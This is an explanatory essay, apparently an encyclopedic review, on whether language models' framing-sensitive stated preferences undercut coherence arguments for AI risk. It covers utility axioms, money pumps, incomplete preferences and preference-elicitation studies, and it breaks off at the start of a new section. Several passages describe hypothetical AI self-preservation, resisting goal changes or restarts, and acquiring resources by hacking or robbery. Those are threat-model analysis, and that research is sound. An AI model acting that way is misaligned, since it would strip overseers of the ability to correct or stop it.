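# Do incoherent stated preferences in language models weaken coherence-based arguments for AI risk?

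## The coherence argument for AI risk, and what "incoherent" can mean

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers now ask these models which of two outcomes they would rather see. The option a model picks is its stated preference. The pick often changes when someone rewords the question, reverses the order of the options or gives the model a different role, even though the options are the same. This is usually called framing sensitivity. It matters to the dispute over whether advanced AI is dangerous because one of the best-known arguments for danger starts from the claim that capable systems will choose consistently.

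Coherent preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. One axiom, completeness, requires an agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or value them equally. Another, transitivity, requires an agent that prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z. An agent that satisfies all the axioms chooses as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and took the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists call such an agent an expected utility maximiser. For example, a gamble with two equally likely results, with utilities of 10 and 2, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the agent would choose it over a certain outcome with utility 5.

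### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. Training, competition and self-correction push capable systems toward coherent preferences.
2. A system with coherent preferences acts as if it were pursuing a goal.
3. Most goals give a system reason to seek power and to resist correction.
4. So capable systems are dangerous unless their goals are right.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out most of these steps in a March 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He began from a theorem of economics, which he read as showing that an agent must either behave as if maximising expected utility or be open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, and a trader could charge for every leg. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. Omohundro argued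 that rivals in markets and in nature punish only the weaknesses they have already found, while a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove every weakness it could foresee, as long as the repair did not take too many resources.

Premise 3 is easiest to see in the chess robot that Omohundro (2013) imagined in *Rational agents have universal drives*. Its utility function rewards only winning games against good players. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. Money and computing power would improve its play, so it has reason to get them, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess.

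The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals give reason to seek the same means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) listed five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He paired the idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that thesis were false, one could hope that an intelligent enough system would arrive at decent goals by itself.

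Bostrom's version requires an agent with a final goal that concerns the future and enough planning skill to see which means serve that goal. It does not depend on premise 1. Bostrom even doubted that the threat of exploitation would force an agent to fix many of its incoherent beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by keeping some of them and saves the effort of fixing them. The passage is about beliefs, but the same reasoning seems to apply to preferences.

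Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the most weight on coherence itself. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he argued that a family of theorems points to the same structure, and that an agent that cannot be described by consistent utilities must be giving up something it wants. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes this. His conclusion about AI is more hedged than people usually remember. He argued that, by default and approximately, a sufficiently advanced machine would *look to us* like an expected utility maximiser, provided we could not see it acting on circular preferences. He accepted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and added that human observers might be unable to spot the remaining lapses.

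Premise 2 has a problem as it stands. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that any observable sequence of behaviour is consistent with expected utility maximisation. Whatever an agent does, one can write down a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others. An agent that lies on the ground twitching is coherent if it values those twitches.

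Grace repairs the argument by considering what preferences a system starts with, an approach that AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also sets out. Take a creature that wavers over whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. If something makes it more coherent, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin, or wanting some exact sequence of red and blue purchases for its own sake. It will also waste less, and so pursue its existing aims more effectively. On this view, premise 2 holds as a tendency for systems that already have ordinary preferences about the world. Grace left open how strong the push toward coherence is, writing that, for all anyone knows, it is often too weak to matter.

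Premise 3 has its own critics. Sharadin pointed out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that, because Bostrom's thesis is about means that raise the chances of achieving a goal, the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. That debate does not depend on how language models answer questions, so the objection from rewording does not affect it.

### The objection from rewording

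The strongest form of the objection is that a system that ranks outcomes by a goal has to produce the same ranking whichever outcome the question lists first, and language models do not. They also contradict themselves when someone rewords the question. General lack of ability doesn't explain this, because the same models can write software and pass professional exams. They are also systems that companies are building and deploying, rather than hypothetical agents like a philosopher's chess robot. On this view, a model without a stable ranking has no goal for the ranking to express, so the reasoning about power and self-protection does not apply to it.

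This challenges premise 1, the claim that capable systems are under pressure to become coherent. Premise 2 is about what follows if a system is coherent, and premise 3 is about what follows if it has a goal, so an incoherent system does not refute either.

Premise 1 describes a trend, so contradictions in today's models count against it only if they fail to shrink as models improve. Yudkowsky's version is about machines whose mistakes people can no longer see, and people can see these contradictions. That makes his claim hard to test now, which protects it but also weakens it. Bostrom's route to danger remains possible if a system can hold a goal well enough to plan for it while answering survey questions erratically. How much the contradictions weaken the argument therefore depends heavily on what the surveys measure.

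### How researchers ask a model what it prefers

The most common method for eliciting a model's stated preferences is forced choice. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt presents two of these as options A and B and tells the model to respond with only the letter of the one it would prefer, so the format does not allow "neither" or "it depends".

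A single reply is weak evidence of a language model's preference, because the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and a program then draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. At temperature 1, the program picks A about 70% of the time. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises A to about 84%. At 0, it always picks A. A temperature of 0 makes results easier to reproduce, but it also makes a 70% preference look like a 100% one. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used 0 for most of their tests and still asked each question three times and averaged the results.

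Option order can also affect a model's answers. Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time, whatever outcome A stands for. If asked only once, it will usually seem to prefer whichever outcome is labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question several times in both orders and pooled the counts, which in this example gives 50% for each outcome. This correctly shows that the model favours neither outcome. But the pooled figure is the same for a model that chooses at random each time and one that always picks the first option, so it hides the difference between these two kinds of system.

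The last step turns the counts into utilities. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the team let an algorithm choose the most informative comparisons. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

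where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. If the fitted numbers also predict comparisons that the fit never used, the answers have an order to them. Mazeika and colleagues reported that they do, and increasingly so in larger models.

### Five things people call coherence

Those researchers call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Other people use the word for other properties. At least five meanings are in use, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between them.

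- Obeying the axioms of choice. A model that would sooner fund a library than a park, a park than a museum, and a museum than a library breaks transitivity.
- Giving the same answer under rewording. A model that picks the library when the question lists it first, and the park when the question lists that first, fails here.
- Matching words with deeds. A model that ranks malaria nets far above a new statue should, if the ranking means anything in practice, try harder when its work can win the nets.
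- Erring the same way on each attempt. Ask for 17 × 24 a hundred times. A model that always returns 398 is wrong but consistent, while one that scatters its wrong answers from 380 to 430 is not. The term for the scattered part, as a share of the total error, is error-incoherence.
- Holding to one aim through a long task. An agent with instructions to cut a portfolio's carbon emissions should still be doing it after fifty trades and a dozen complaints from shareholders.

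The premises as stated concern the axioms, not framing sensitivity, which is whether preferences change when a question is reworded. A model might have a perfectly transitive ranking under each wording, yet a different ranking for every wording.

Testing whether a model's behavior matches its stated preferences takes the most elaborate setup. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first fitted utilities to a model's forced choices, using the same Thurstonian method. It then gave the model two versions of a task that differed only in the outcome a fictional sponsor would fund if the work won a competition. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Judges compared the two pieces of work in both orders. If the ranking acts as an incentive, the work done for the high-ranked outcome should win more often.

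Holding to one aim matters most for premise 3, because resisting correction or gathering resources takes many steps in the same direction. A model can hold to one aim quite well and still be very inconsistent when questions are reworded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, is the clearest example.

Khan and colleagues included it among five leading models of the time. They took 180 questions from an international opinion survey and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answer scale or by asking for a number instead of words. All five models' answers shifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries.

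Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models each manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent was given a goal, such as minimising emissions, then received emails and news articles that pushed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, without telling it to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget spent on goal-aligned stocks, compared with a run without pressure, so a drop from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting.

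These results have caveats, some of them fairly serious. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, so the two teams may not have tested the same model. The goal came from the instructions, so the result shows that the agent could keep a goal, but not whether it had one of its own. How steadily the models kept the goal also depended partly on how strongly the prompt emphasized it. When the prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, all four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, which is heavy drift. Adding sentences about their "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly.

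*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) ran a similar trading simulation and found that recent models keep to a profit goal well when under pressure. But when given a history in which a weaker agent has already drifted from the goal, they often continue to drift.

### Noise, absence or context

If a model changes its answer when the wording changes, we can interpret this in three ways, which have very different consequences for the argument.

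The incoherence could be noise around a real preference. The Thurstonian model assumes this, treating each utility as varying randomly around a fixed mean. If that is right, averaging over wordings should converge on one ranking, and a fresh set of wordings should give the same ranking. Premise 1 would then hold up fairly well, because contradictions between individual answers would not be evidence against an underlying goal.

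A model may have no preference, and the question may create the appearance of one. Khan and colleagues revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-4o values lives differently by country. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o did favour some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons, and all eleven countries scored exactly 0.50. At least some of the ranking therefore looks like a product of the format. But "No preference" could mean that the model values all lives equally, which is a coherent preference, that it has no ranking, or that it learned in training to answer sensitive questions diplomatically. Adding one life to one side could distinguish the first two, because a model that values all lives equally should then choose that side, while a model with no ranking need not.

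Or the preference could be real but relative to context. Khan and colleagues also asked models to rate job application letters as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The role made a significant difference on three of the six cultural dimensions they tested, among them individualism and long-term orientation, and none on the other three. They treated this as instability, since the roles ought not to matter. Still, a shift that follows the role is not random scatter. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) takes the idea further: having found that *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026)

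## What decision theory proves about agents with inconsistent preferences

Premise 1, the claim that capable systems are under pressure to become coherent, relies heavily on the idea that inconsistent preferences make an agent worse off, so a capable agent would get rid of them. Whether they do make it worse off depends on the kind of inconsistency and on what the agent remembers from one choice to the next.

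### The four axioms

The standard result is a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Two of the theorem's four axioms are completeness and transitivity, which here covers indifference as well as preference. The other two concern chance.

- Independence. An agent that prefers a library to a park must also prefer a 10% chance of the library to a 10% chance of the park, if the other 90% leads to the same museum either way.
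- Continuity. Suppose an agent ranks a holiday above an evening at home, and an evening at home above a plane crash. Then some risk of a crash must be small enough that it would take the holiday, and some risk large enough that it would stay in.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that it prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ p(x)·u(x) > Σ q(x)·u(x),

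where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome x.

The axioms mostly make an agent's preferences shorter to describe. Without them, an agent could have a separate attitude to every pair of the 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' survey. If its preferences are complete and transitive, a single ranking of the 500 outcomes determines its preference between any two. Gambles over those outcomes add infinitely many lotteries to compare, but if the agent satisfies all four axioms, 500 numbers, one for each outcome, still determine all its preferences.

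The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't cover trades, losses or opponents, so it gives no reason to expect that an agent will satisfy its axioms. An agent that does satisfy them need not calculate anything, and its utilities can be any numbers. An agent that cares only about parrots can satisfy the axioms as easily as one that wants to run the world. In a world without chance, the independence and continuity axioms would be irrelevant, and the theorem would show only that the agent has a ranking of outcomes. It would be strange if the danger of AI followed from that alone. To make predictions about machines, people add the argument that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited.

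### Two money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 30 units. A trader offers C for A, and the agent pays, leaving it with 29 units. The trader then offers B for C (28 units) and A for B (27 units). The agent has A again but is three units poorer. After ten rounds, it has willingly made thirty trades and has A but no money.

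The other money pump works even when the agent's preferences contain no cycle. An agent is choosing between contracts with two delivery firms, X and Y. It values the Y contract at 5. It values the X contract at 7 when a trader describes X as "on time nine times in ten", but at 3 when the trader describes X as "late one time in ten". Under either description, its ranking is complete and transitive. The agent starts with Y, hears the first description and pays one unit to switch to X. Then it hears the second description and pays one unit to switch back. It again holds Y but has lost two units, although neither firm has changed.

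With these numbers the trader can charge any fee below 2, but if the wording moved X only from 5.5 to 4.5, a fee of one unit would stop both trades. So a model whose survey answers flip with the wording is not necessarily open to this pump, because a survey question has no fee. Randomness doesn't protect the agent much. If it accepts the first swap 80% of the time and the swap back 70% of the time, a trader who keeps asking needs on average 1/0.8 + 1/0.7, or about 2.7 offers, to collect two units.

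An agent can escape the wording pump without giving up anything it wants, by converting both sentences into the same figure before valuing X. To escape the cycle, it has to drop one of its three preferences.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales rejected three claims used to make predictions about AI from money pumps: that a money pump supports every axiom of expected utility theory, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps to predict its behaviour.

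The claim about axioms is weakest for continuity. An agent that refuses any risk of a crash will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, just as it would to remove a 10% risk. That looks foolish but doesn't guarantee a loss, and Bales found no money pump against agents that violate continuity that does.

Bales made the same point about preferences that Bostrom had made about beliefs, that a weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it. A would-be exploiter also has other methods, such as lying or knowing more about the stock market, which work just as well on an agent that obeys every axiom. Coherence also has a drawback beyond the computation that Yudkowsky conceded, because it takes effort that could go into understanding markets. Self-repair can create a problem too. Suppose Omohundro's self-repairing machine has the cycle above and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor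 will pay to swap C for A, which its builder regards as paying to be worse off. Bales ended up with a much weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes systems toward approximate coherence, most of all where that risk is serious.

His best evidence is that company boards survive in a highly competitive environment even though their preferences can be cyclic. Boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are cyclic even if each member's are consistent.

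### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. Writers on AI risk had often claimed that certain theorems show that any agent that can't be described as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this claim.

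Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and neither do the related results of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. On Thornley's reading, Omohundro's derivation does not address completeness.

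We can prove a small theorem of the missing kind. If an agent can name a price for switching between any two worlds, and no loop of switches ever earns a trader a profit, then the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. But the first assumption already requires complete preferences, since the agent must have a price for every switch.

So the dispute comes down to completeness. An agent that has to choose between two options may pick one without preferring it or being indifferent. Thornley's test for this third possibility is to sweeten one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the bigger pot once a dollar is added to one of them. But many people who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. If A is the egg, A+ is the egg with a dollar, and B is the album, these people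 prefer A+ to A but have no preference between A and B or between A+ and B, which is a gap that completeness rules out.

The extra life suggested earlier as a follow-up to GPT-4o's "No preference" answers is a test of this type. Suppose a model picks A and B equally often and picks A+ over A 95% of the time. If all three utilities have the same variance, the Thurstonian formula implies that the model should also pick A+ over B 95% of the time. A figure near 50% would point to a gap. But the fitting procedure could hide the gap by giving B a very large variance, which would make the gap look like noise.

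Agents with preference gaps can be money-pumped too. Suppose an agent holds the egg and is willing to swap it for the album, then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It ends up a dollar worse off than if it had kept the egg. But its preferences allow both trades and don't require either. Under a policy Thornley proposed, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg it refuses the egg minus a dollar. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. An agent that loses money because it didn't know which trades were coming lacked information, and its preferences may be fine.

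The policy doesn't make the agent's preferences complete, because a complete ranking can't produce the agent's pattern of choices across runs. In one run, it takes the album and from then on acts as if the album were worth at least as much as the egg, so an observer who saw only that run could write down a complete ranking. But if the agent starts again, it may keep the egg, and adding a dollar to either option still won't settle the choice. Bales leaned towards treating such an agent as complete. Because he was interested in modelling behaviour, he suspected that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes.

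John Wentworth and David Lorell have a stronger reply. Wentworth once described an agent that, given either an anchovy or a mushroom pizza, won't trade it for the other, and he saw nothing wrong with this. In *Why Not Subagents?* he retracted that view, and he and Lorell argued that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

Suppose the agent is a committee of two, an anchovy lover and a mushroom lover, and either can veto a trade. A coin toss will decide which of two trades is offered tomorrow. One would give the anchovy lover 5 units of utility and take 1 from the mushroom lover, and the other would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the trade that hurts them, both get 0. If they sign a contract today to let either trade through, each can expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. A committee that keeps signing such contracts behaves increasingly like a single agent with one utility function.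 *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that a system that ends up at an undominated choice will, with probability 1, have lost the strong kind of incompleteness.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers this with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent compares whole plans. Among the plans that are currently acceptable, the agent picks any that no other currently acceptable plan strictly beat earlier. Petersen proved that an agent with gaps that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The proofs cover agents that re-plan at every step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they would do afterwards. They also cover agents that reason backwards from the end, without that restriction. Such an agent would sign the committee's contract, because the plan that includes it is better for both members.

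The rule might indirectly complete the agent's preferences, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern. Petersen argues that it doesn't. A mule that can't compare hay with water picks one arbitrarily and walks toward it. Its destination is then predictable, but its preferences haven't changed. For agents that don't know which choices are coming, Petersen proved that no completion happens if no new options appear, and that if they do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much completion can happen. A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves all the trammelling to the first step. That reply has some force, since a plan that covers every contingency settles a great deal at the start.

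The argument matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using gaps to build agents that accept shutdown. An agent with a gap between continuing to run and being shut down has no reason to give anything up to prevent shutdown. If gaps persist in capable agents, premise 3 applies less generally.

Preference gaps also cause problems when chance is involved. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, noted that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life, yet orthodox theory offers no guidance to people who have them. In a puzzle known as opaque sweetening, a coin toss determines which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Each prize is equally likely to be in either box, so the extra dollar makes the left box the better gamble. But however the coin landed, the person doesn't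 prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* concludes that reason requires taking the left box, but there is a respectable view on which either box is fine, which suggests that the rules for such agents are still in dispute. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proved that with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options, independence conflicts with the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

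Thornley seems right that no theorem shows a capable agent must have complete preferences. But the defence of incomplete preferences requires an agent that plans and remembers the options it turned down, and a language model that starts each conversation afresh does neither across conversations.

### Does next-word prediction rule out coherence?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this weakness is built into language models. They choose words by probability, either taking the most likely word or drawing one at random, and he argues that neither method can reproduce the structure of rational belief or choice, even in an ideal model.

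He starts with belief. A and B are events that can't both happen, and the model weights three forecasts by how likely each is to be right, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first forecast puts A at 30% and B at 40%, so it puts "A or B" at 70%. The second puts them at 10% and 20%, and the third at 20% and 10%, so both put "A or B" at 30%. For each question, the model outputs the most likely answer. That is 30% for A and 40% for B, but 30% for "A or B", because the second and third forecasts agree on that number and have a combined weight of 0.6.

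If the model's answers are prices for bets that pay $100, it buys the bet on A for $30 and the bet on B for $40, and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it down $40. If A or B happens, it collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither happens, no more money moves. The model loses $40 in every case, so these bets form a Dutch book.

A person with the same doubts would take the weighted averages, which are 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", so the first two add up to the third. Goldstein correctly adds that drawing answers at random makes single replies even less consistent, but the average of many random draws tends toward those three figures. The Dutch book here comes from taking the most common answer, and querying the model repeatedly and averaging the numbers removes it.

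Preferences work in a similar way. Suppose the model spreads its probability over rankings of three actions.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Rankings with a total probability of 0.6 place A above B, so the model picks A over B. It also picks B over C and C over A, each with a total probability of 0.6. This is the same cycle as in the company board example, with probabilities in place of votes, so the one-unit pump works on the model too.

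A model can spread its probability over every possible ranking without having such a cycle, so Goldstein's claim that spreading it over enough rankings guarantees one is too strong. Suppose A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the model picks between any two in proportion to their weights. It then picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 67% and A over C 75%. All six possible rankings have some probability, but a model that outputs the likelier answer chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, with no cycle. If it draws its answers at random, it will produce a cycle in about one in five runs of the three questions, though its likelier answers still form a consistent ranking. Uncertainty makes cycles possible, but whether they appear depends on how the probability is distributed across rankings. Goldstein partly concedes this when he says that the frequency of cycles depends on whether the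 model's uncertainty is confined to rankings that largely agree.

The argument explicitly assumes semantic coherence, meaning that the model's probabilities depend on what sentences mean, so that "yes" to "is A true?" is exactly as likely as "no" to "is A not true?". Real models fall short of that, so they may be incoherent for more ordinary reasons too. The argument also explicitly assumes that the model stays uncertain about likelihoods and preferences. Goldstein says the problem with choosing the most likely answer arises only if the most probable hypothesis has a probability below one half. Above that, the model's answers all follow that hypothesis and agree with one another.

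Goldstein mentions reinforcement learning in a footnote and sets it aside because a model trained that way still outputs words according to probabilities. But he expects uncertainty to persist because next-word training rewards a spread of predictions and penalises extreme ones. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a high score, so if one answer always scores better than another, the average score is highest when the model always gives the better answer. Developers can add a term that rewards variety, but nothing in the architecture prevents the probability of one answer from reaching 99%. If a model gives each of three consistent answers with 99% probability, random draws produce a cycle about 1% of the time. The barrier to consistency therefore comes from the training objective, and later training can weaken it. This doesn't show that later training has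 done so for preferences, since rewarding a model for working code doesn't directly train it to settle on a ranking of parrots and property rights.

Tool use removes more of the problem. A model can write its three forecasts and their weights into a short program, which returns 21, 25 and 46. This avoids the mismatch between likely words and good bets, though the weights can still be wrong. Goldstein also allows that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, since its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. He distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts as long as the conversation. An agent that stores its past choices in a file and reads them back extends that context and can also follow Thornley's policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's steadiness in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation was consistency within one context.

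The remaining result is about separate conversations that share no memory, but it still has consequences. Goldstein argues that having beliefs and desires takes some minimum of coherence, and that next-word predictors may fall below it. He treats human lapses as noise or bias around a real attempt to get what one wants, and a language model's output as simply following its word probabilities. The company board is a problem for this argument, since its choice rule is just as mechanical and it still pursues profit fairly well.

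Goldstein hopes that people could money-pump a rogue AI, offering it trades until its resources are gone, even if it knew that it was exploitable. This would require the system to keep trading with its opponents through copies that share money but not records. A system that had managed to acquire resources could keep records of its trades or stop responding. Anyone else, including thieves, could also exploit it in the same way. Goldstein also suggests that short conversations may be safer, because preferences could harden in long ones. He also worries that an agent that exists only within a conversation may resist a restart, because it can't count on its successor to share its goals.

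### Any behaviour maximises something

Everything so far has assumed that outcomes stay the same when their descriptions change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed how much depends on this assumption. Shah starts from a point Grace also discusses, that whatever an agent did, some utility function ranks its actual history above all others. In the summary in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah concludes that maximising a utility function doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, since not all behaviour is goal-directed.

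The same trick removes the apparent inconsistency in a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get the apple back. Its preferences look intransitive, but it may value a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. These are six different outcomes, and the preferences over them contain no cycle.

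Framing-sensitive answers can be made consistent in the same way, by counting each description of an outcome as a separate outcome. In the delivery example, let "X, described as usually on time" be worth 7, "X, described as sometimes late" be worth 3, and Y be worth 5. The agent paid one unit to move from 5 to 7 and later one unit to move from 3 to 5, so each trade was an improvement. Between the trades, the value of its contract fell from 7 to 3 because the trader described X differently.

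That drop means that if the wording is part of what the agent values, the agent should be willing to pay the trader up to 4 units to keep quiet. An agent that would never pay for silence doesn't care about the wording, so the redescription misstates its preferences. One can keep the redescription by including the refusal to pay in the outcome as well, and so on without limit, but then the utility function only records what the agent did.

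The axioms don't say when two descriptions count as the same outcome, which is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI risk. Anyone who says that language models are incoherent because rewording changes their answers needs a rule for this. A natural rule is to count differences in the world but not differences in wording. That is surely right for delivery firms, but it is less clear for the roles in Khan and colleagues' test with job application letters, because a hiring manager and a career coach might reasonably care about different things.

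If preferences that flip with the wording count as coherent, then the claim that capable systems will be coherent excludes nothing and gives no prediction about whether they will seek power. An agent whose utility depends on hearing a pleasant sentence, for example, has little use for computing power or money. Bales concluded that we can learn nothing about advanced AI from expected utility theory without restricting the utility functions, for instance to goals without limits of time or place, such as one point for every chess game won. That restriction has to come from knowledge of how these systems work, which people had hoped the theorem would make unnecessary.

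Training may favour preferences about results over preferences about sentences, because a process that scores a system on final results gives no credit for steps that lead back to where it started. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he missed a connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. The axioms don't determine how strong any such pressure from training is.

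The flips may also reflect incomplete preferences. According to *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), description invariance, the principle that a change of wording alone should not change a preference, presupposes completeness, and an agent without complete preferences can show framing effects and still be rational. If a model has a preference gap between X and Y, the wording may tip which one it picks without contradicting any of its preferences. Charging a fee for each swap distinguishes this case from the delivery example. A model with a gap will let the wording decide when the swap is free, but it has no reason to pay one unit to go from Y to X and another to go back. A model that pays both ways has two opposed preferences. In the usual survey, the model picks a single letter and pays nothing, so the results fit either kind of model.

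## Whether capable systems are pushed toward coherence

Premise 1 is a forecast, and the strength of the pressure toward coherence can't be derived from any axiom. Contradictions in current models' stated preferences therefore matter mainly as evidence of how strong that pressure is.

It also matters whether the push toward coherence acts on a system's final values or on its competence within a task. Final values are the things a system wants for their own sake, whatever its task. Competence within a task is the ability to keep to an aim, wherever the aim came from. Training could make an agent very consistent at booking flights without giving it any stable goals beyond the booking.

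### A force of unknown strength

Grace treats coherence arguments as describing a force toward coherence, not an outcome. Writing for AI Impacts, she says they won't "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". She sees three ways they could have an effect. An agent may have an incentive to fix its own preferences. Its makers may have an incentive to fix them, or a selection process may favor coherence. Or coherent rivals may outcompete it. All three are called coherence pressure.

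Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for agreeing to evening visits only. The user now pays $6 a week for evening-only access to a gym that originally cost $5. One can always invent a preference that makes these purchases consistent. But suppose the program's actual preferences are for the user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and it weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is working against its own preferences, and it or its maker has a reason to change them.

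So the force depends on what is going on inside the agent, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought this was the weak point. In the comments on Grace's AI Impacts post, he compared utility to the health points of a video game character, which fall with each injury until the character dies. One could prove theorems about health points, and real health is clearly related to them, but nobody knows how to find a person's number. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing that doctors should ration care as if patients had health points would still be a big advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with rationing, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver that way. His point limits what we can predict from Grace's force. We have some reason to expect that an agent will stop wasting money on gyms, but much less idea which of its wants it will keep when it does.

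The same discussion narrowed the disagreement with Rohin Shah. Shah accepted that the argument makes sense, at least sometimes, for a system that already wants something, but he objected to the step from "intelligent" to "wants something". Grace suspected that the force toward coherence is absent in a system with no goals, but she couldn't say whether it becomes substantial as soon as a system has any goals or stays weak until the system is nearly a perfect maximiser.

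In a later AI Impacts page, Grace gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences, and the likely loss must be big enough to bother with. The agent must also take the loss as a reason to become coherent and be able to alter its own preferences.

People meet these conditions only partly. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays $5 million 10% of the time, $1 million 89% of the time and otherwise nothing. Removing the same 89% chance of $1 million from both options leads many of them to switch to the $5 million gamble, which violates independence. Grace notes that humans still violate such conditions after hundreds of thousands of years. She doesn't take this as strong evidence about AI, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution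 ages, and how hard it is to become more coherent depends on the machinery available.

### Why reform and not the reverse?

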